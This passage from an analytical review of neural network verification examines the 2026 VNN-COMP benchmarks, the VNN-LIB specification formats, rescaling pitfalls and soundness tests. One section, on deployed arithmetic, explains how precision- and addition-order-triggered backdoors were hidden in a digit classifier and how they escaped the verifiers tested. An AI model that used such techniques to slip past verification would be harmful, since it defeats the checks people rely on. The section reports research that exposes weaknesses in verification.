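Still, tools earn points for correct verdicts even without a proof. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs, reports "unsat", meaning that the property holds, when its estimated output range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026, SobolBox reported that 115 ACAS Xu instances held and received no penalties, and it received full marks on two other benchmarks. On cGAN, whose networks generate images, its penalties for two incorrect results exceeded the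 points it earned for 19 correct ones. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "unsat" verdicts as a long-term requirement.

### A census of the 2026 properties

Ladner and colleagues do not classify the properties by origin, so the counts below are new. They combine the report's instance totals with the proposers' descriptions, and another reader would classify some properties differently. "Share of score" is each group's share of the maximum total score, with all benchmarks weighted equally.

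| What the properties require | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances | Share of score | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule from the application | acasxu, nn4sys, ml4acopf, collins_rul, lsnc_relu, cersyve | 603 | 18% | 25% | 602 |
| A stable answer when a data point changes slightly | cifar100, tinyimagenet, vit, cora, malbeware, metaroom, yolo, challenging_certified_training, traffic_signs, vggnet16 | 1,225 | 36% | 42% | 1,019 |
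| A correct answer throughout a learned or embedded input region | safenlp, dist_shift, cgan | 1,173 | 35% | 13% | 1,172 |
| Synthetic tests of the verifiers | relusplitter, sat_relu, soundnessbench, tllverifybench | 312 | 9% | 17% | 311 |
| Agreement with a linear approximation | linearizenn | 60 | 2% | 4% | 60 |

Fewer than one in five instances encode a rule from an application, and that figure is generous because it includes all six benchmarks in the first row, where someone who knows the application could explain why the output condition matters. In several of them, the input region comes from data or a random draw.

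LSNC-ReLU, for example, concerns a network that controls a small four-rotor drone. The proposers train a second function, V, that behaves like an energy. If V falls at every step, the drone must settle at its target. This condition comes from a classic result in control theory, but each instance checks it only on a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and the proposers choose the rings at random. They also replace the physics of the drone with a small network trained to approximate it, so that verifiers only have to handle ReLUs.

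The Collins benchmark, which predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, mixes hand-written if-then rules with properties that a script generates around test points, and the report does not give the proportions. In ml4acopf, the conditions are constraints on an electricity grid, but the inputs are small changes to a recorded load. Moving both benchmarks to the second row would reduce the first row to 472 instances, or 14 per cent. If both the input region and the condition must come from a person's knowledge, few instances qualify apart from those of ACAS Xu and cersyve, which together make up 6 per cent of the track.

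Classifying some benchmarks differently would raise the figure. Counting all 120 Relusplitter instances as application rules would bring the first row to 21 per cent, though only some of them reuse ACAS Xu properties. The cGAN benchmark also has something like a rule, since it requires a generated image to show a vehicle at the requested distance.

The placements of MetaRoom and malbeware in the second row are less certain than the others. MetaRoom's regions are boxes of pixel values, but the proposers obtained them by simulating tiny camera movements. For malbeware, the report gives only the application (malware classification) and the network sizes. The benchmark applies the same 50 specifications to three networks with about 4,000 inputs each, which suggests small changes to 50 samples.

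SafeNLP alone supplies 32 per cent of all instances and hence most of the third row. Its input regions are boxes around numerical representations of sentences, which nobody can read as statements about language. SafeNLP considerably affects the total number of verified instances, but it contributes only 4 per cent of the maximum score because benchmarks are weighted equally.

### Properties chosen for their difficulty

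Within these groups, proposers usually choose properties by how hard they are to verify. This affects even the benchmarks whose conditions come from experts.

Ml4acopf is the clearest case of expert-designed properties. Electricity grid operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce, and a neural network can learn to predict the solution. The proposers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, check the network's predictions against four kinds of constraint: power must balance at every node, lines must stay within their thermal limits, and generator outputs and voltages must stay within their bounds. An engineer would recognise all four as real requirements.

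A network will not meet such constraints exactly, so each property allows a tolerance. It has the form

for all loads x′ near a known load x, the violation v(x′) is at most τ.

The proposers adjusted both τ and the size of the region by testing whether projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack, could easily find a counterexample. Their version of the attack finds none in the final benchmark. They did not derive τ from what the equipment can withstand, as an engineer could.

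So if one of these properties holds, the violation stays below a level that a simple attack had already failed to exceed. This does not show that a grid could bear that level, and the proposers acknowledge that the changed loads do not exactly match physical laws. The verification was still worth doing. Of the 69 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 62 and found counterexamples for six, which the simple attack had missed.

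The ViT benchmark contains two small transformer image classifiers. Its proposers discarded every test image for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that a basic bound-propagation method could verify, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample on any of the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. The networks misclassify about 40 per cent of unaltered test images, which these results do not show.

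The filter also makes wrong "holds" answers harder to detect. The competition normally detects them when another tool finds a valid counterexample, but here the proposers had removed the images with counterexamples that an attack could find. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200 instances, although it had decided only 49 of the 200 in the CIFAR-100 image benchmark. It received full points, which reduced the winner's score on ViT to 61.5. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition cannot check this. The proposers warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. For this reason, the same team kept some instances with known counterexamples in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

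Challenging Certified Training selects its properties by running time. Konstantin Kaulen, who is one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers to be robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out. For each network, Kaulen then sampled two properties that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30 per cent of the benchmark, six times their share of the full set.

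α,β-CROWN decided 63 per cent of these instances in the competition, compared with 95 per cent in the original runs. Part of the difference comes from the competition's time limit, which averages six minutes per instance, but most comes from the sampling. The lower figure is useful for comparing verifiers, but it is a poor guide to what fraction of a classifier's inputs a user could expect to verify.

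The properties in TLL Verify Bench have no real-world meaning. Each network has two inputs between −2 and 2 and one output, and the property checks whether the output stays above or below a random number, with the direction also chosen at random. The proposer intended the number to fall inside the network's output range about half the time. A number inside the range gives a violation in either direction, and a number outside it gives a violation in only one, so about three quarters of the properties should be violated. In 2026, only 12 of 32 were. This discrepancy matters little for testing verifiers, but it would be serious in a benchmark that someone read as evidence about networks.

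### The 2026 results

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, with one incorrect result. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, and it finished ahead of verifiers that research groups have developed over years. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

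SuperSimple, also contributed by Kaulen, is a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and stops if neither decides the instance. It decided 1,551 instances, almost half as many as the winner, and gave 14 incorrect results. More than half of its successes came from safeNLP. It decided 149 of 150 instances on malbeware, so by Kaulen's criterion that benchmark has little value for measuring further progress.

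The application rules were harder for SuperSimple, which decided 141 of the 603 instances (23 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of the instances with learned or embedded regions. But the leading tools can already decide nearly all of them. Only one of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided comes from an application rule, while 206 concern small changes to data points. Organisers and teams who want benchmarks that still separate the best tools therefore have reason to add more perturbed images, or to use larger networks and wider regions with the existing rules.

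The winner also found violations of application rules in 88 instances: 47 from ACAS Xu, 17 from Collins, 12 from LSNC-ReLU, and six each from cersyve and ml4acopf. Each violation earned 10 points, and the competition rules require no further action. In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared a counterexample with the lookup table and found that the error was in the network. The competition has no step in which a proposer examines the counterexamples and decides whether to repair the network or the property.

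In the extended track, tools found violations in all 50 instances of monotonic_acasxu and all 50 of smart_turn_multimodal. A requirement that fails every time may be a deliberate stress test, a property that nobody trained the networks to have, or a mistake in the file. Neither benchmark came with a description that explains which of these applies.

### The arguments for this design and against it

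Ladner and colleagues define the goal as an objective comparison of the scalability and speed of verification methods. Much of the procedure suits this goal. All teams use machines of equal cost, read the same file formats and run without intervention. Easy instances waste expensive computing time because every good tool gets the same score on them. For example, nine tools solved all 60 instances of linearizenn. Random thresholds and filtered images do no harm in a speed test, because its instances need not resemble deployment.

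The organisers also hope to help the field as a whole. VNN-COMP's 2025 website cites SMT-LIB, a shared format and problem collection for constraint solvers, as a case in which standardisation helped research advance. It describes benchmark selection as "community driven". An open call does bring in outsiders such as Collins Aerospace and the power-grid researchers, who would otherwise have had to persuade each tool team separately to work on their problems. In 2026, seven tools decided every Collins instance.

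The open call has drawbacks too, and *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes several from a user's perspective. Developers see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their tools and settings to them, whereas users typically run a tool with its default settings. A single ranking also makes one tool look best everywhere, although a lower-ranked tool may solve instances that the leader cannot. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and the verifier PeregriNN had similar results on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

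König criticises research papers more harshly. He finds that their authors often test a verifier on a few benchmarks made for that purpose and compare it with rivals chosen for unclear reasons. He credits the competition with partly correcting this by using a larger and more varied set of networks.

For his own comparison, König collected 79 image classifiers from earlier work and ran eight verifiers with their default settings, which took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. On 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU-based verifiers solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. At least one of the three GPU-based verifiers solved 2,308, and all three solved 948. A user who picked one tool from a ranking could therefore miss many instances that another tool would solve.

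The 2026 results weaken this objection for the regular track as a whole. α,β-CROWN left only 209 instances undecided, so no combination of other tools could have added more than 7 per cent to its total. It also had the best or joint-best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. The point about tuning still holds, because the developers had prepared their tools for these benchmarks. The team behind NNV, which came fifth, says it tailors its approach to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

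König's remedy is to make benchmarks representative, which he defines as matching real-world instances in difficulty. This does not address what the properties mean. In practice, he takes his networks from the verification literature and assumes that they resemble those on which researchers usually test verifiers. He uses only local robustness properties, arguing that most verification tasks can be translated into that form. Such a translation preserves the verdict, but someone still has to choose the original property.

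Some proposers have tried, on their own initiative, to avoid weaknesses in earlier work. The cersyve team points out that most existing benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the possible states, and it requires its own properties to hold throughout a bounded state space. The safeNLP team rejected the film reviews that earlier work on language had mostly used, because their link to safety was unclear. It chose questions to medical chatbots and questions about whether a chatbot is human. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues propose benchmarks that track progress from year to year, stricter checks of soundness and, eventually, proofs that a program can check. They do not propose asking people who know the applications to review the properties.

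## Does the benchmark file say what the expert meant?

Once an expert has settled on a rule, someone has to write it as a file, and the verifier's result applies to that file. Sometimes the format cannot express the rule, so the file's author changes the network instead. More often, the author writes the rule in rescaled numbers that the expert would not recognise. Even when the file is right, a wrong answer from the verifier can go unnoticed, because nobody knows the right answer for most instances.

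### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left out

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file makes assertions about numbers whose names begin with X or Y. By convention, X stands for an input and Y for an output, and the network itself sits in a separate ONNX file. For the small network from the worked example, with y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the query has the same five assertions as before, with X_0, X_1 and Y_0 in place of X[0], X[1] and Y[0]. The last one reads:

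```
(assert (< Y_0 -0.5))
```

The VNN-LIB format works only for properties of one run of one network with one input array and one output array, which excludes properties that compare two runs or two networks, or that concern hidden neurons. The files also grow with the network. Cordeiro and colleagues' example is local robustness for a network with 792 inputs, which takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, more than most people will proofread.

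Version 1.0 had no formal grammar either, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different dialects. Specialists also describe the format differently. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both accounts may be accurate, because without a grammar, what a file could contain depended on the tool.

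### Putting the property into the network

Proposers whose properties did not fit the format usually rewrote the network until they did. LinearizeNN is a mild case. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the property requires the output y to stay close to a linear formula:

A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U.

The limits on y depend on the input x, but the file could only compare outputs with fixed numbers. The proposers therefore added a skip connection, which copies the inputs to the output side, and a linear layer that combines them with y. The file then needs only fixed limits. The controller inside the enlarged network is unchanged, so a proof about the enlarged network also holds for the controller if the added layers are correct.

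In the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf, far more of the requirement is in the network. The first part of the model predicts how to run the grid, using only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The second part calculates how badly that prediction violates each constraint, using sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. The proposers put this calculation in the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The VNN-LIB file therefore only has to limit the size of the violation. To check that the benchmark balances power correctly at every node, an engineer would have to read the network's graph. A wrong sign there would change the requirement without changing the VNN-LIB file. The verifier also has to bound sines and cosines that the first part of the model does not compute.

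NN4Sys changed the system under test. One of its applications is the learned index, in which a neural network predicts where a database has stored a record. The original design is a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs in the next stage. Selecting networks this way was inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported by them, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. This network has different weights and makes different errors, so a proven limit on its errors guarantees nothing about the tree. The proposers say that they tailored both the networks and the specifications to the competition.

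Other benchmarks combine several components in one file. Each cersyve network, for example, contains a safety certificate, the control policy and a model of the system that the policy controls. Roy and colleagues object to such merging for two reasons. First, if a property needs two copies of a network, a verifier given only one large graph cannot reuse the bounds computed for one copy on the other. Second, the verified file is no longer the one that runs in deployment. Deleting the added layers undoes the change in LinearizeNN, but this is not possible for the learned index because the verified network was never part of the original system.

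### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in 2026, has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A file now begins with its version number and then declares its networks. Suppose the small network must also be monotonic: raising x₂ while x₁ stays the same must never lower y. This compares two runs, and in version 2.0 the author can declare the network twice:

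```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output P real [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output Q real [1]))
(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= A[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= B[1] 1.0))
(assert (== A[0] B[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] B[1]))
(assert (< Q[0] P[0]))
```

The last three lines describe a counterexample, in which two inputs have the same x₁ but the second has a larger x₂ and a smaller output. No such pair exists, because y equals 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂, depending on whether x₁ or x₂ is larger, and both expressions increase with x₂.

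Under version 1.0, the author would have had to build a new network that takes x₁, x₂ and an increase d, runs the small network at x₂ and at x₂ + d, and subtracts one result from the other. If the file only restricts x₂ and d to values from 0 to 1, x₂ + d can reach 2, outside the original square. To prevent this, the author could add x₂ + d as a second output and require it to be at most 1, so a condition on the input would appear in the file as a condition on an output. Without this step, the verdict would cover a larger region than the expert described.

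Version 2.0 also accepts networks with several inputs, such as an image and its metadata, and lets a file constrain a hidden layer by name. The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, for instance before and after retraining. Because Version 2.0 allows linear expressions over inputs and outputs, LinearizeNN's formula could go into the specification, where people can read it. The power-flow constraints could not, because the grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine.

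The type system rejects a file that refers to the eleventh output of a network with ten, or that compares a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. It cannot detect a wrong threshold or a self-contradictory precondition. A verifier matches the declared inputs to the ONNX file's inputs by order, so if two inputs have the same shape and type, an author can swap them without causing an error.

Proposers adopted version 2.0 quickly, and the competition's organisers plan to move fully to it next year. But only four benchmarks, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, existed solely in version 2.0. For the rest, tools could use the old file when they met a construct they didn't recognise. The 2026 report still describes how the proposers of ml4acopf, LinearizeNN and NN4Sys rewrote the networks, so the new files are probably translations of the old ones.

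### From feet and seconds to network inputs

Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training, so that a distance in thousands of feet does not outweigh an angle in radians. The expert writes the rule in the original units, but the benchmark file has to use the rescaled ones. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap.

Translating Property 1 of ACAS Xu into the benchmark file involves rescaling its limits. The two speed limits become the 0.45 and −0.45 mentioned earlier. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) lists an offset of about 7.519 and a scale of about 373.95 for the output, so the limit of 1,500 on the score becomes (1,500 − 7.519) / 373.95, or about 3.991.

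| Quantity | The rule as published | The rule on the network's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed | at least 1,145 ft/s | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder speed | at most 60 ft/s | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | at most 3.991 |

A VNN-LIB file does not record which scale its numbers are on. If an author left the speed unconverted at 1,145, the file would describe an ownship flying at about 1.26 million feet per second, and a verifier would still return a verdict. If the author converted the inputs but left the score at 1,500, the real limit would be about 561,000, and the property would hold for almost any network. People might not investigate that result, because it is the one they hope for.

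Rescaling can be reversed exactly, but other translations lose information. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that a network receives as 0 or 1. A specification can state "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such input doubles the number of cases, so ten inputs give 1,024. Most authors therefore write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. If the property holds on that range, it holds for both yes and no. But a counterexample at x = 0.97 has no meaning in the application, so a "violated" verdict may not reveal a fault.

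In their account, a full argument for safety has three steps. The first, which is the only one a benchmark verdict covers, is to prove that the network satisfies a property of its numeric inputs. The second is to prove that this property implies the requirement stated in the problem's units, and the third is to prove that the requirement makes the surrounding program correct.

### Letting a compiler do the translation

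Two specification languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let the author write the rule in its original units. In Vehicle, the author also supplies the functions that convert a real situation into network inputs and the network's outputs back into real quantities. The compiler then produces the low-level queries. It can also turn the same text into a training objective or export the result to the proof assistant Agda, where an engineer can prove properties of the whole program. Cordeiro and colleagues considered Vehicle the only attempt to address the embedding gap, between real quantities and network inputs, in a programming language, but they noted that it connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

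CAISAR comes from CEA-List, which also develops the verifier PyRAT. CAISAR's specification for property 1 contains the published limit of 1,500 and a function that rescales the inputs. The compiler automatically adds the rescaling to the ONNX graph as extra operations, a step the LinearizeNN proposers did by hand.

Alberti and colleagues compared verifiers' results on the ten ACAS Xu properties in the usual rescaled form and in the original units, using one network for each property. PyRAT settled six in rescaled form but only two in the original units, because the extra operations slowed it down and the other eight timed out. The verifier nnenum settled all ten in rescaled form. In the original units, it gave the same verdict on seven and crashed on three because of a known bug in its ONNX parser. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in the original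 units, although all three hold. It also reported one for property 10 in rescaled form, where the standard version of Marabou proved the property. Rounding may explain that contradiction, since CAISAR writes numbers in double precision and the networks use single precision. CAISAR's developers reported the problem to Marabou's developers.

The experiment shows that a compiler can remove one source of human error, though with a considerable loss of speed, and that the operations it adds can expose bugs in verifiers. The compiler still relies on the author's scaling constants. If these differ from the ones in the deployed software, the proof will be correct but will cover the wrong inputs.

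The documentation also contains mistakes. The 2026 report's overview table lists the input size of Yolo, an object detector, as 1 to 308 numbers, which is the entry for NN4Sys. Yolo's input is a 3 × 52 × 52 image, or 8,112 numbers. The report's statistics count one network for safeNLP, while the proposers describe two, perhaps because the two files have the same name. Neither mistake affects a verdict, but both would confuse anyone checking the files against their descriptions.

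### Instances with a known answer

The competition has to accept a "holds" answer that no tool refutes, such as ACT's answers on the vision transformer benchmark in 2026. Such answers can be wrong. In 2023 the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of the same benchmark, and no participant could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Several groups have since built instances whose answers they know in advance.

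Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random logic formulas as ReLU networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or c". Manino knows which fifty formulas have a solution, meaning a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause, and which fifty have none. The unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) encodes the clause above by giving 0 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 1 if all are 0. Other units rule out values between 0 and 1 with expressions such as x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The property is violated exactly when the formula has a solution, so the benchmark can reveal when a verifier wrongly reports that the property holds or wrongly reports a violation. But all its networks are fully connected with one hidden layer, so it cannot test how a verifier handles images or transformers.

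In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain known counterexamples. They generated random points with random labels and chose a second point near the edge of the allowed region around each. They trained the network to misclassify that second point by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 models with up to 75 inputs each, covering nine architectures. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, they kept the 206 that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports "holds" on any of these instances must be wrong.

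Three well-known verifiers failed the test. Marabou's 2023 version gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with tanh units and 19 on two vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. Both tools compute their bounds with the same software library, which probably contained the bug. One of the two pooling networks has only one planted counterexample, and the published tables list NeuralSAT as both proving and refuting the same property for it, so the evidence against NeuralSAT comes from the other network. There, it falsely proved all nine instances in one of its two modes and three in the other.

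A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still be unsound, because the test catches only fairly large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the bounds they compute. The first false proof appeared only when the bounds were shrunk by 26 to 50 per cent, depending on the model. With smaller errors, the bounds were presumably still too loose to prove anything, so the tools timed out and produced no false proof.

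The 2026 competition uses a narrower version of SoundnessBench, with two networks and 60 instances. Its networks use only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs, which most verifiers support. The bugs found in 2024 were in average pooling, tanh and transformers, so this version would not have revealed them.

Planted counterexamples can expose false proofs but not false alarms. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) instead builds networks that are robust by construction. In one design, two units receive the same signal s with different offsets, and the output depends on the difference ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), which is never negative. But if s ranges from −1 to 1 and a verifier bounds the two units separately, the best lower bound it can prove is 0 − 1 = −1. As more such pairs are added, the verifier's bounds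 get steadily worse, though the true answer is still obvious to a mathematician. Another design maps the whole input region to a single point and feeds that point into a network of any size, so the output must be constant.

They ran five verifiers on 225 of these instances, with ten minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. Many instances went unproved because the tool could not read that type of network, but several verifiers also reported counterexamples that cannot exist. Most of these false reports came from numerical tolerances. For instance, when the researchers computed the exact distance at which a network's answer first changes and set the allowed perturbation to 99.9 per cent of it, several verifiers still reported a violation.

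A separate set, with perturbations slightly beyond that distance, exposed a more dangerous bug in a popular verifier, which the paper's main text does not name. The verifier mishandled properties that are violated when any one of several output conditions is met, and it reported "holds" for properties that were false. Local robustness with more than two classes has this form. The developers have since fixed the bug.

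Some of the known answers are more certain than others. Most of Troxell and colleagues' constructions rest on short algebraic proofs, but the exact distances come from an optimisation solver, which also rounds its numbers. The answers for those 31 instances therefore depend on the solver, though not on the verifiers. The competition does not yet score tools against known answers, although Ladner and colleagues say they will explore doing so.

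### When opposite answers both count

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the result depends on rounding. Earlier competitions therefore allowed a small tolerance, which could change the property being checked.

Suppose the small network must return at least 0 on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The property holds, and one tool proves it. Another tool submits the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.0001, where y is −0.0002. The output is below 0, but the input lies just outside the square. If the organisers allow errors of up to 0.0001 in the input, they have to accept the counterexample, and both the proof and the counterexample count as correct. According to Troxell and colleagues, the 2025 competition settled disagreements over tolerances by majority vote.

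In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They run the network themselves on each submitted input, always with the same version of the ONNX software, and ignore the tool's reported output. If the result violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid, and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the result misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still receives full points, but other tools are not penalised.

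Under this rule, the input in the example fails. But the tool could submit x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 instead, where y is exactly 0. This is not a violation, but it is within the tolerance, so this tool and the one that proved the property would both earn full points for opposite answers. The new rule does stop a near miss from overturning a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise. A stricter rule would penalise tools that find a true counterexample very close to the limit, where the organisers' software may round the other way.

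A fixed tolerance also matters more in some benchmarks than in others. In ACAS Xu, a tolerance of 0.0001 on the rescaled scores is about 0.04 on the original scale, which is negligible next to a limit of 1,500. In a benchmark whose outputs differ only in the fourth decimal place, the same tolerance could cover most of their range.

### The arithmetic of the deployed network

The small network showed that a property proved for the ideal network, which computes with real numbers, can fail in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the ideal one, because rounding makes its output depend on the order in which the computer adds. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next representable number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged. Computed from left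 to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

They used this effect to hide backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. A single added neuron computes a sum whose result depends on how the computer does the arithmetic, and a certain result makes the network give wrong answers. With a precision-triggered backdoor aimed at 32-bit machines, the network classifies 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit.

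Three other backdoors depend on the order in which numbers are added, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. A network with the first of these backdoors, run with the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, got 0.11 per cent of images right when it received one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including relatives of α,β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the precision backdoor. All ten caught the easiest of the order backdoors, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest. The hardest one adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a large number ω (2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic). The result is 512 if the computer adds the ones first, but 0 if it starts with ω, because every 1 is then lost to rounding. A verifier that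 follows only the usual order does not cover the second case.

The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight set-ups that the researchers tried, so one could regard it as theoretical. They argue that a verifier should cover every order a system may use, because users rarely know them all. The precision backdoor is harder to dismiss, because people often train, verify and run a network at different precisions.

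The experiments show that a proof that is valid for a network in exact arithmetic can fail completely when the network is deployed. They do not show how often this happens by accident, because an attacker has to build these networks deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts an output only slightly and matters mainly when the output is close to the limit. As a sign that rounding does matter in practice, Cordeiro and colleagues cite some VNN-COMP benchmarks on which verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic return counterexamples that do not occur in the network as it runs.

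VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption about arithmetic explicit. Declaring inputs and outputs as "real", as in the monotonicity example, lets the verifier use ideal arithmetic, but the proof may not hold for the running network. Declaring them as "float32" requires the verifier to respect 32-bit rounding. Even the "float32" declaration does not fully determine the answer, because the ONNX file does not fix the order of additions. ONNX has no formal definition of its operations yet, and its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a formula.

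Simple interval arithmetic becomes sound again if the deployed computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. The engineer then has to verify the network for a particular machine and repeat the work when the hardware or the library changes. In networks that compute with integers, the order of addition does not affect the result as long as the numbers stay within range. But these networks need different verification methods, which the leading verifiers in the competition mostly do not use.

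## Do hand-written properties cover the inputs met in use?

A benchmark file can state an expert's rule exactly and still cover inputs that the network rarely receives. Checking this requires a record of real inputs. The best records come from neural networks that run computer systems, such as those that choose streaming video quality or regulate internet traffic. These networks usually have a few dozen inputs, each with a clear meaning, and they replace older algorithms whose decisions researchers can log. Researchers can use these logs to count how often a hand-written rule applies and how often a reasonable decision breaks it.

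### Rules for video streaming and internet traffic

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues wrote rules that later researchers have used as a standard of comparison. Most of these rules concern two networks, Pensieve and Aurora.

Pensieve works inside a video player, which downloads a film in chunks of about four seconds and keeps a buffer of chunks it has not yet shown. Before each download, Pensieve picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but makes each chunk slower to download, and the video stops if the buffer empties.

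Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data. For each recent step it receives three measurements: the latency ratio (the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far), the latency gradient (whether the delay is rising or falling) and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrived).

| Network | Rule | The situation in numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually changes its rate | gradient −0.01 to 0.01, latency ratio 1.00 to 1.01, sending ratio 1 | no violation within 10 steps |
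| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | the same | violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, it lowers its rate at once | the same delays, sending ratio at least 2 | violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, it eventually lowers its rate | the same delays, sending ratio at least 2 | no violation within 8 steps, then timeouts |
| Pensieve | If chunks arrive quickly, it eventually leaves the lowest bitrate | buffer at least 4 s, downloads under 4 s | violated |
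| Pensieve | If chunks arrive slowly and the buffer is nearly empty, it eventually chooses the lowest bitrate | buffer 4 s, downloads over 4 s | no violation within 8 steps |

The violations are clear faults. In one, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. In another, Pensieve streams an entire short video at the lowest quality although the connection could support higher quality.

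The rules are hard to dispute when stated in words, but their numerical limits are narrow. On a connection whose smallest delay is 50 milliseconds, "excellent conditions" allow only half a millisecond of extra delay in each of the ten recent measurements. A single reading of 51 milliseconds puts the input outside the region. Eliyahu and colleagues call such constants "somewhat arbitrary" and the choice of them "fairly ad hoc". They also advise caution about the violations, because they had retrained or adapted the networks to suit their verifier and because some of the real systems override the network where it might fail.

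The paper also gives four short rules for DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a cluster of computers, but it mixes up two of them. It reports that the first rule holds, then describes it as the rule that a single large job must start when the cluster is idle. That is the second rule, for which the same paragraph reports a counterexample.

### From "unambiguous" to "better-to-obey"

He, Wei and colleagues (2022) were initially more confident about such rules for NN4Sys, the competition benchmark for computer systems. In *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, they argued that because computer systems have exact semantics, specifications in this field are "unambiguous" and therefore straightforward to develop.

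Their first example, the learned index, supports this. Its only input is the key of a record. If K[i] and K[i+1] are neighbouring keys in the database, DB gives the true positions of their records and ε is the permitted error, the rule for the network F is

for all k between K[i] and K[i+1], DB(K[i]) − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ DB(K[i+1]) + ε.

About 150,000 keys give about 150,000 such rules. Together they cover every possible key between the smallest and the largest, including keys not in the database. Complete coverage is possible here because the network has a single input and the right answer is known for every input.

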